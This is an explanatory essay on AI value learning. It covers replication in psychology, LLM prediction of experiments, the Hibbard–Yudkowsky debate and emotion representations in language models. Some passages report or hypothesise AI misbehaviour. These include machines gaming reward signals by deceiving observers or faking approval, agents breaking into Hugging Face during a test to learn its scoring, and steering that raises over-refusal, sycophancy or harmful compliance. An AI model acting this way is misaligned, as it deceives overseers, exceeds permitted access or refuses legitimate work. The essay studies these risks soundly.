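The learner also keeps track of where each of its models is valid. Scientists rarely derive one field from another. Ecologists, for example, can't calculate how a forest will grow from the physics of its particles, so they use simpler models that work within certain limits. A model of a family's tastes might likewise be reliable for dishes similar to those they already eat, but useless for predicting whether they would like to give up meals and live on a nutrient drip. The learner would keep to similar dishes, or do more research before considering the drip. Better models would let it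 safely do more, so it would have its own reason to study human preferences. Under the proposal, the pace of new technology might even come to depend on how fast AI systems can survey people about what they want from it.

Its proponent makes a larger claim, that a dangerous value learner would avoid the errors that alignment researchers usually worry about:

1. An AI system can improve itself to the point of threatening humanity only if it can do science and engineering.
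2. Reliable science requires the system to notice when a model no longer applies. It also requires the system to correct for statistical traps, such as the tendency for the best-looking of many uncertain options to be worse than it looks.
3. A value learner's account of human preferences is another scientific model, so it would apply the same skills there.
4. A value learner that pushed a flawed account of human preferences too far would therefore be too poor a scientist to be an existential threat.

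The first two steps are plausible, although a system that masters one science, such as chemistry, might remain naive about people. The proponent accepts this but argues that a value learner would recognise the gap as an urgent problem and close it before increasing its own power. To do that, the system would have to know that it is naive, and people who are naive about others often don't know that they are.

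### Accurate answers to the wrong question

The third step is the weak one. Scientific skill helps a system estimate a quantity accurately, but it does not ensure that the system is studying the right quantity. For example, a video service's AI system might study how long people keep watching. It could maintain rival hypotheses, run careful experiments and know exactly which viewers its models cover, but it would still know little about whether viewers are glad they spent the evening that way.

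When a physicist's model is wrong, a measurement eventually contradicts it. The video system could be wrong about what viewers feel and want and still always predict their watching time correctly, so measuring watching time would not reveal the error.

A model can even predict average answers more accurately for the poorer of two questionnaires. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one based on the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis and the other on an astrology textbook. It then predicted the average answer to each question before 600 people took both. Its predictions correlated 0.71 with the real averages for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one. But people's answers to questions about the same supposed trait were less consistent on the astrological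 questionnaire. The researchers cautioned that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

A defender could reply that the proposal is about value learners, whose target is human preference by definition. Such a system would treat "people want whatever they watch longest" as one hypothesis and test it against others. But the test needs evidence about which quantity reflects what people want. The system might ask viewers whether they regret the time they spent watching, and give their answers more weight than their viewing. That would be sensible, but the extra weight is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and statistical skill can't supply it. The argument gives good reason to expect a capable system to pursue its target carefully, but somebody still has to give it the right target.

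### How many findings hold up

Human scientists also make the errors in the second step. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) cites the low rates at which researchers have reproduced published results in several fields. Sarma and Hay had proposed giving AI systems a starting account of human values drawn from research on emotion, so errors in that research would carry over into the account.

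The best-known test of whether psychology findings can be repeated came from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers who repeated 100 published studies and reported the results in 2015. The original studies found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, in 97 per cent of cases. The repetitions did so in only 36 per cent, and their effects were on average about half as large. About 25 per cent of the social psychology findings were successfully repeated, compared with about 50 per cent in cognitive psychology. This is a problem for an AI system learning people's values from published research, because social psychology covers much of what it would need to learn.

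Later projects used larger samples and found somewhat better results. In 2018, a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science, and 13 (62 per cent) held up. Effects were again about half the original size. Other researchers had bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. That year, the Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychological findings with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories, and 15 (54 per cent) held up.

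Muehlhauser cited a study of jam shoppers as evidence that people choose worse when they have more options, while noting that others had failed to replicate it. In the study, 30 per cent of shoppers who saw six flavours bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw 24. When researchers combined published and unpublished studies of choice, the average effect of extra options was close to zero. An assistant that trusted the original study might hide options from people to help them choose.

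Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, or a stink too faint to notice, changed people's moral judgments. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of whether unrelated feelings of disgust make moral judgments harsher. They found a small effect, strongest for smells and tastes, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An AI system that treated the original finding as settled would have a reason to discount a moral objection raised in a room that smelled bad.

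Sarma, Hay and Safron propose that researchers identify "linchpin" results, which support large bodies of other work, and replicate those first. They suggest starting with the findings that theories of emotion rest on. Anyone could nominate studies on a shared site, and experts would debate the nominations. They might use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Sarma and colleagues later opened an online project to collect nominations.

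They acknowledge that replication can't settle every dispute, and they recommend workshops and special issues of journals for the rest. These may clarify a disagreement but have no obvious way of ending it. Panksepp and Barrett, for example, could accept the results of the same experiment on frightened rats and still disagree about whether the rats felt fear.

### The arithmetic of trust

In 2005, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis showed how to estimate the share of positive findings that are true. It depends on three numbers:

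- the share of tested hypotheses that are true
- the power of the studies, which is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists
- the threshold, which is the probability that a study finds an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 per cent are true, with 50 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. They will detect 100 of the 200 true effects, and 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will look true by chance. So 100 of the 140 positive findings, or about 71 per cent, are true.

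This assumes that researchers report every result honestly. In practice they may try several analyses and publish the one that works, or drop participants who spoil the pattern. Suppose that a fifth of the results that should have been negative appear as positive:

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 800 |
| Properly positive | 100 | 40 |
| Properly negative | 100 | 760 |
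| Negative but reported as positive | 20 | 152 |
| All reported positives | 120 | 192 |

Now only 120 of the 312 positive findings are true, or about 38 per cent. The share falls mainly because there are many more false hypotheses than true ones to misreport.

If an honest replication with 90 per cent power succeeds, the probability that the finding is true rises from 71 to 98 per cent in the honest field and from 38 to 92 per cent in the other. If it fails, the probability falls to 21 and 6 per cent respectively. Under these assumptions, 66 per cent of replications would succeed in the honest field and 38 per cent in the other. The three projects' rates of 36, 54 and 62 per cent lie within or close to that range. This is only a rough check, because a replication may also fail when the original study overestimated a real effect and the new sample is too small to detect its true size.

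The calculation matters most when a conclusion depends on several findings. If an account of human values needs five independent findings to be true, and each has a 71 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all five are true is 19 per cent. At 38 per cent each, it is below 1 per cent. After one successful replication of each finding, these figures rise to 90 and 65 per cent. This is a strong argument for first replicating the results that important conclusions depend on. It is also a reason for a value learner to give each finding a probability and to prefer conclusions that several lines of research support separately.

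AI systems can already do part of the work of checking published research. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind published economics articles, using data and code supplied by the original researchers. Across 4,452 sets of files, the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be as trivial as a misprinted digit. Rerunning a calculation also can't show whether a finding was a fluke, because that requires testing new participants.

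### Who took part

A finding may hold up whenever researchers test it on the same kind of people and still be wrong about others. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Many participants were students.

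Research on fairness shows why a value learner needs evidence from more than one kind of society. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Students in industrialised countries typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and often reject very low offers. Henrich and other researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made the lowest offers and almost never rejected one. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. A system that had learned about fairness only from students would wrongly see the Machiguenga as mean and the Au as irrational.

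Many Labs 2 found much less variation. The effects it tested were about as strong in Western, wealthy samples as in others, and those that failed to replicate tended to fail everywhere. But the team had chosen findings that researchers could test quickly by computer or on paper, and many of the participants were students wherever they lived. The study is therefore good evidence that location alone explains few failed replications, but weaker evidence about how people far from any university divide their food.

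### Predicting results

A language model is trained on much of the published literature. If it has learned general patterns of human behaviour, it should be able to predict the results of experiments that were not in its training data, and so help with situations that nobody has studied.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message, others don't, and all answer the same question. The team gave GPT-4 the experimental material and descriptions of imaginary participants, and asked how each would respond. They averaged the simulated answers in each group and took the difference as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated 0.85 with the real results, which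 equalled or beat human forecasters.

GPT-4 might have been repeating results from its training data. The team's later paper in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), therefore separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted by the time that data ended. The correlations remained high.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that it estimated them to be about twice as large as they were. Doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, so the correlation doesn't reveal this error. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters overestimated effects in the same way. The error could change a value learner's decision. A reminder that makes people slightly healthier and slightly more anxious may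 be worth sending if the health benefit is as large as predicted, but not if it is half that.

The predictions were also less accurate for a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to experts' predictions. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone. The team also tested whether the model could pick out effects that need replicating, the task that Sarma, Hay and Safron wanted to give to panels of experts.

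Training a model on participants' individual answers improves its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, their best model predicted the spread of answers 26 per cent more closely than its base model did, and it outperformed the larger GPT-4o by 13 per cent. Matching the spread is harder than matching the average, and more useful for a system that must allow for people who disagree.

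Predictions are less reliable outside surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested a system on 276 economics experiments in everyday settings. It was right 78 per cent of the time overall, but was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar test on 319 field experiments, with about the same overall accuracy and worse results for studies of gender or non-Western settings. These are among the subjects where a value learner most needs help, and they overlap with the gaps in psychology's samples.

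Language models also struggle when the effect of one influence depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. It reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, such as "people feel better after a visit", but only 47 per cent of the interactions, such as "a visit helps if it comes from a friend but not if it comes from a salesman". Interactions are common in human feeling. For example, how a family feels about a rabbit can depend on whether it is a pet or food.

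*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a neuroscience test in which test-takers see two versions of a study's summary, one real and one with altered results, and must pick the real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that language models averaged 81.4 per cent and 171 neuroscientists 63.4 per cent. A model with extra training in neuroscience reached 86 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

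To check whether models had memorised results, Luo and colleagues compared how predictable each passage was to a model with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. If a model predicts a passage far better than its compressibility suggests, the model has probably memorised it. They found no sign of memorisation in the test passages.

BrainBench counts the published result as the right answer. If some published findings are false, a model can score well by predicting what researchers tend to report. The survey experiments in the Nature paper are less prone to this problem because the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to publish only the analysis that worked.

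All these tests concern groups. To predict individuals, researchers build "digital twins", which are language models given information about a particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts in a series of preregistered studies and found five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they model. A robot that consulted a digital twin of a widow would learn something about widows, but it should still ask her whether she wants a visit.

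AI's ability to predict how groups respond can already be used for harm. The Nature team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. Bickley points out that a model which refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

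## From knowledge of human feelings to a goal

A con artist may understand a lonely widow's feelings better than her children do. He knows which compliments please her and which worries keep her awake, and he uses this knowledge to empty her bank account. A kind neighbour who knew the same things would care how she felt and visit her more often.

AI systems can have the same gap between knowledge and motive, so designers need a way to turn an account of human feelings into a goal.

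### Hibbard's plan

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed using learned knowledge of human feelings to set the goals of AI systems. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recogniser into more capable machines as the source of their reward, so that those machines would learn whatever behaviour made people happy.

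In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard explains why he preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Any set of laws contains ambiguities that a judge must resolve. If the machines are the judges, the laws offer no protection, and if people are, the cases will be too complex for them. Hibbard also expected machines that knew billions of people to be able to manipulate society in ways nobody could understand, so he thought their motives mattered more than their rules.

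Hibbard foresaw that the plan could go wrong if the machine were rewarded for average happiness, because it would gain from the death of an unhappy person. Suppose, with invented figures, that five people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and a sixth scores 2. The average is 7, but it rises to 8 if the sixth person dies. Hibbard wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He later added that a dead person should count as maximally unhappy. Scoring the sixth person as 0 after death would lower the average to about 6.7.

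### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful machine built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He made his full case in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, now online at Read the Sequences.

The argument starts from the fact that any set of training examples fits many concepts. Yudkowsky uses pictures of 65,536 pixels, but pictures of four black-and-white pixels show the same thing. There are 16 such pictures, and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels 10 of the pictures, 64 ways remain, because each of the other 6 could go either way.

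How a learner sorts the unlabelled pictures therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he could never trace to a source. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly sorts 100 photographs held back for testing but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky adds in the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that someone who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same photographs and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

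Concepts that classify every training example the same way can classify cases differently in new circumstances. The table shows how three concepts that Hibbard's recogniser might learn would sort five cases.

| Concept | Happy person smiling | Person frowning | Cat | Molecular smiley | Person whose face a machine has fixed in a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | Yes | No | No | No | No |
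| Human smile | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anything shaped like a smile | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first three cases, a machine cannot learn from it to tell the concepts apart. Some new cases are hard for people too. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody then faced the question.

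The last premise is that a powerful machine searching for the highest score will find the cases where the concepts disagree. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that making one person happy takes 1,000 units of energy and scores 1. A molecular smiley takes 0.001 units and scores only 0.01, because the recogniser rates it as very unlikely to be a person. With a million units, the machine can score 1,000 by pleasing people or 10 million by making smileys. This assumes that the machine adds up the scores. Averaging them, as Hibbard later suggested, would remove the reward for quantity, but the machine would still gain by giving everyone whatever expression scored highest.

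This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes a target. Smiles are a useful, if rough, sign of happiness because people seldom have strong reasons to produce them without making anyone happy. A machine rewarded for smiles has such a reason, and a powerful machine would also be able to act on it.

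### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard objected as soon as he saw a draft of the criticism. In the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he pointed out that he had never proposed using networks like those in the tank story. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, could build a recogniser more accurate than people. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

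Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can distinguish a photograph of a smiling person from a picture of a smiley, because the files contain different data, but neither file contains a label showing whether it should earn a reward. A more intelligent machine would see the difference more clearly but still have no reason to sort them as Hibbard would.

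Yudkowsky is right about this, and the original plan also fixes the recogniser too early. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and designers then freeze the result and use it to reward a more capable machine. That machine may come to understand happiness far better than the recogniser does, but its reward still comes from the recogniser. Hibbard's reply works only if designers wait until they have a recogniser that already sorts new cases as people would.

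By then, Hibbard had changed the plan in a 2004 paper, which replaced the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when people are happy by the recogniser's current standard. People could then correct the recogniser as the world changed, for example by objecting when it counted a molecular smiley as a happy person.

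Yudkowsky replied that the machine could also manufacture agreement, for example with tiny loudspeakers that chirp approval. The revised plan is vulnerable to this because the recogniser determines whose agreement counts. If it mistakes a talking doll for a person, the doll's approval will reinforce the mistake. The revised plan is still better than the original while people remain in control, because they can catch such errors early.

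Hibbard rejected his earlier idea of fixed recognition, though he was not sure it was bound to fail. He thought a superintelligence might realise that people would be happier if they could take other physical forms, and might modify itself to keep recognising people in those forms. Yudkowsky objected that this was a prediction of what Hibbard himself would do in the machine's place.

Readers still argue about whether Yudkowsky described the plan fairly. His critics point out that Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and bodies together, while Yudkowsky discussed a machine that valued smiles. They are right that smileys would not satisfy Hibbard's machine, since a smiley has no voice or posture. But a machine that looks for more signs of happiness could still choose the easiest way to produce them, such as giving people a euphoric drug that may make them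 smile, laugh and relax.

Yudkowsky's defenders add that a recogniser trained on observers' labels may learn what looks happy to those observers, including their mistakes. A machine rewarded by this recogniser would learn to deceive the observers.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of producing a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaGo later learned Go by predicting experts' moves and then playing against itself. Even without searching ahead, its network won 85 per cent of its games against the strongest open-source program. Neural networks generalise from examples much better than the essay suggested. However, every game of Go ends with a clear result, and there is no equally clear measure of human happiness.

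### The pointers problem

A machine that has the right concept still has to find what it refers to in the world. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If they include news reports of mass graves, she ranks it low, and the system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

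She wants the genocide not to happen, whether or not she hears of it. In Wentworth's terms, her values depend on latent variables, things that she infers but doesn't directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. In simplified form:

the act she prefers = the act with the highest expected U(X)

Here X stands for the things she cares about, U is the value she puts on them, and the expectation uses her own picture of the world. The AI system's picture has different parts, so to pursue U it has to work out which of them correspond to X. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because her ideas feel to her like pointers to real things.

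Suppose a widow wants her son abroad to be happy but knows about him only from his letters. A system could help the son or forge cheerful letters. If she never finds out about the forgery, she will react the same way to both, so the system can't learn from her reactions that she cares about the son and not the letters. Suppose she also wants her late husband's ghost to be at peace. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate picture of the world corresponds to that wish.

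The system could ask her to rank its possible actions instead of pictures, but she can't foresee all their effects. Some actions may not fit into her picture of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. If the system adopts her picture, it will repeat her mistakes in its predictions, but if it keeps its own, her values may not be defined there.

Wentworth thinks the problem can be solved for at least some concepts. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about others, so even an alien with a very different mind would have reason to form the concept of a tree. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, good learners form the same concepts because the same patterns help all of them make predictions. Some support comes from children, who learn what a word means from a few examples. Those examples would not be enough unless children already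 divided the world much as their parents do.

A machine is more plausibly going to learn the human concept of a tree than the human concept of happiness. Yudkowsky argues that people draw the boundaries of some concepts according to what they care about, and there is no reason to expect a machine without those concerns to draw them in the same place. Even if a machine did learn the human concept of happiness, designers would still have to connect its goal to that concept. A good model of people would represent both what makes them happy and what makes them look happy, since both help to predict what they do, and the goal would have to be connected to what makes them happy.

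### What language models' understanding shows

Language models seem to support part of this hope, because they learned human concepts from text. Matthew Barnett relied on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which used GPT-4 as evidence against the older worry. His claim is narrower than many critics supposed. He accepts that researchers at MIRI never expected a powerful AI system to misunderstand people, and he addresses the separate problem of specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome.

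A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, so designers could not use it as the function that assigns values to outcomes. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, so designers could ask a later model that also handled images to judge an outcome, and use its answer as that outcome's value.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI once thought this would be hard. Soares discussed the Disney film Fantasia, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and explained that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect language models to fail in this way. He grants that specifying values is not a completely solved problem, and that a model that can judge outcomes may not care about them.

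Yudkowsky replies that the hard part is getting a system to act on human values. In his view, complexity matters because the more complex the values are, the more designers have to get into the system's preferences. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He concedes that he did not foresee GPT-4 and did not word his older arguments with such a model in mind.

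Another critic notes that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, but nobody thinks that program would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answer that a stranger is slow and knows little about the situation, while a language model inside the system could use everything the system knows.

A stronger objection is that training can't distinguish a system with human values from one that wants only approval. Failed predictions reveal a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted preferences, so developers have to correct the preferences by rewarding good behaviour. Both systems will behave the same way wherever developers check, so they will earn the same rewards.

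Some researchers expect training to favour whichever goal is simpler to specify, given what the system has already learned. Suppose, with invented figures, that specifying human values takes 40 yes-or-no choices and specifying approval takes 30. If each extra choice halves the odds, approval is about 1,000 times as likely to become the system's goal. A better understanding of people might reduce the figures to 20 and 10, but the gap would still be 10 choices, so the odds would not change. On this view, Barnett's evidence is encouraging only if better understanding makes human values simpler relative to rival goals, and the evidence does not show that it does.

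The historical record is awkward for Yudkowsky too, because in a 2008 essay he described the real problem as communication. He argued that no set of examples could fully convey the boundaries of a concept like "good", which suggests he was worried about more than whether the system would care. His defenders reply that the danger was that a system would fully understand goodness only once it was too powerful to correct. Language models acquired a rough understanding while developers could still retrain them. This is progress, but the two sides still disagree about whether a rough understanding is enough.

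A year later, Barnett restated his point as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what users mean. This is true of most everyday requests, but there have been serious exceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Models of that generation could easily have explained why people would object to the break-in.

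### Emotions inside language models

A model's answers alone are not enough to judge whether its understanding of human feelings motivates it, so researchers have begun to examine its internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models infer emotions from descriptions of situations through internal structures that resemble the evaluations of events in appraisal theories of emotion.

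Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used 211,225 short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged a model's internal activity over the matching texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts, which gave them a direction inside the model for that emotion. They also had the model rate each emotion word for pleasantness and arousal (how calm or activated the feeling is), then searched for two directions that reproduced these ratings.

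In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the fit was close, with correlations of 0.97 for pleasantness and 0.87 for arousal. The emotions formed a rough circle, as in a well-known psychological model of human feeling, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen models, and Anthropic researchers independently found a similar one in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Because the researchers chose the directions to fit the ratings, the close fit is weak evidence by itself. They therefore compared the directions with people's ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for pleasantness but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because arousal depends on context, which single words lack. The models seem to match people's judgments of what is pleasant better than their judgments of what is exciting.

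The team then steered the models by adding these directions to their internal activity during text generation. Steering towards pleasantness made the text more positive. Lowering arousal raised Llama's refusal rate from 20 to 86 per cent on OKTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Raising arousal cut its refusal rate from 87 to 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Raising arousal also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users. Steering in random directions had no systematic effect.

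The representations therefore influence behaviour, but they don't work like compassion, because compassion would not lead a calm person to refuse harmless questions. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism. Words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", and words typical of compliance, such as "sure", lie in different regions of the emotional map. Steering makes one kind more likely, which changes the answer.

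Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B by pleasantness, arousal and sense of control. This changed the model's reasoning, safety and performance on multi-step tasks, where the effects accumulated from one decision to the next. Some emotional states improved both ability and safety, but stronger steering did not always have a stronger effect. The team compares this to human performance, which tends to be best at moderate arousal.

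*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces emotional expression to circuits of neurons and attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Adjusting these circuits controlled the emotion in a text better than prompts or ordinary steering did, though the study covered only English and six emotions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering shifted a model's classification of a text to the intended emotion more than 80 per cent of the time for most emotions, across three models and several languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked as expected in all nine models it tested, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

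These results are strong evidence that a model's knowledge of emotion affects what it does. They don't show that the user's feelings motivate the model, since a con artist also changes how he talks to fit the mood he is faking. Researchers could test this better by changing the model's estimate of how a user feels without changing the conversation, then seeing whether the model gives up something else it was trained to pursue, such as a high score, to make the user feel better.

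### Extending values to new cases

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes the value generalisation problem, which would remain even if a system cared about people. People care about far more than their actions can reveal, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

Stuart Armstrong has worked on a similar problem for years. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI system should extend a concept when the world turns out to be different. It might have to revise its idea of mass after learning about relativity, or decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. In 2026 Armstrong argued that alignment depends on extending values in this way.

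He argues that a goal such as preventing human suffering refers to parts of the system's model of the world, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the system adopts a better model, perhaps one made of quantum fields. A system can safely drop a factual concept such as money if it predicts just as well without it, because experience will show if that was a mistake. But a system meant to serve humans must not drop the concept of a human, and no experiment can settle whether that concept covers an imperfect computer copy of someone's mind.

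Armstrong sees Goodhart's law as the same kind of failure, in which a system relies on a proxy outside the conditions where it worked. He thinks many safeguards have the same weakness. For example, designers may want a system to act only on the uncoerced judgment of a well-informed person. Holding a gun to her head is clearly coercion. But if her child is about to die and there is no time to explain, she would want the system to press her to act, provided it had not caused the danger or let it develop. Nobody has a definition of coercion that settles all such cases in advance.

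In Armstrong's account, people handle new cases by noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, choosing the concepts that matter in it, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but often fail to question how someone has described the situation. To show this, he adapted a story in which Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. In Armstrong's version, which doesn't mention a bird, a man grabs a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and denies that the fellow is human. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised the allusion but still concluded that the fellow was human.

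This was a single prompt, and Armstrong admits that it was misleading. Many human readers would probably give the same answer. One critic observed that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model was given only a few words. The example illustrates the skill well but is weak evidence that models lack it.

Armstrong argues that even a system that was excellent at working out what people would want in new situations might pursue something else. He therefore wants designers to build the method for extending values into the system's goals from the start, so that the system acts on the extended values as it works them out. He calls his early results promising, but the programme is still largely a plan. He accepts that it is risky, because the same skill would make a system more capable in general. He would rather add the skill to weak systems now than to powerful ones later.

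A partial version could still be useful. If Hibbard's machine could recognise that its training had not covered molecular smileys, it could stop and ask someone. But a machine rewarded only for smiles would have no reason to ask, so its designers would also have to make it care about the answer.

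## What happens when the learned account is wrong

An AI system that cares how people feel can still treat them badly if its account of their feelings is wrong. Suppose an assistant chooses the videos a woman sees in the evening. It could make four kinds of error:

- Its human model is wrong. It takes her late viewing as a sign of taste, when she is simply too tired to switch off.
- Its measure is wrong. It counts the minutes she watches, and she regrets many of them.
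- It has studied the wrong people. It learned from viewers who rate videos, and she never rates any.
- Its account was right until its own recommendations changed her tastes.

More data of the same kind corrects none of these errors, and may make the system surer of its mistake.

### A wrong model of the person

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so value learning can work only if small errors in the model cause small errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) showed that this is true in some cases but not in others.

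Hong and colleagues proved that, when the possible acts form a continuous range, someone could construct a person for any set of observations whose choices the noisy-choice formula describes almost perfectly but whose preferences the learner gets backwards. In a version of their case with some figures added, a woman can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner sees her choose 0.9, applies the formula and concludes that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low ones, but she chooses settings in a band around 0.9, a trillionth of the dial wide, about a billion times more often than the formula predicts. This affects fewer than one in 1,000 of her choices, but the learner has seen only that one. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice, because it puts the bias exactly on the acts that the learner happened to see.

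Their good case rests on a condition about how behaviour depends on reward. Roughly, as a reward rises, an act that has become less likely must not become more likely again. Then:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

Here c is larger when behaviour reveals more about the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

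Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of human behaviour affect what a program infers about people's goals. They used simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and ten real players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. The team trained a model to imitate them, then gave the inferring program a range of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the players, the better the program inferred where they were trying to land, and no small error caused a sudden failure. However, the program had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

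Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small error in a system's assumptions about how much a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can make it infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

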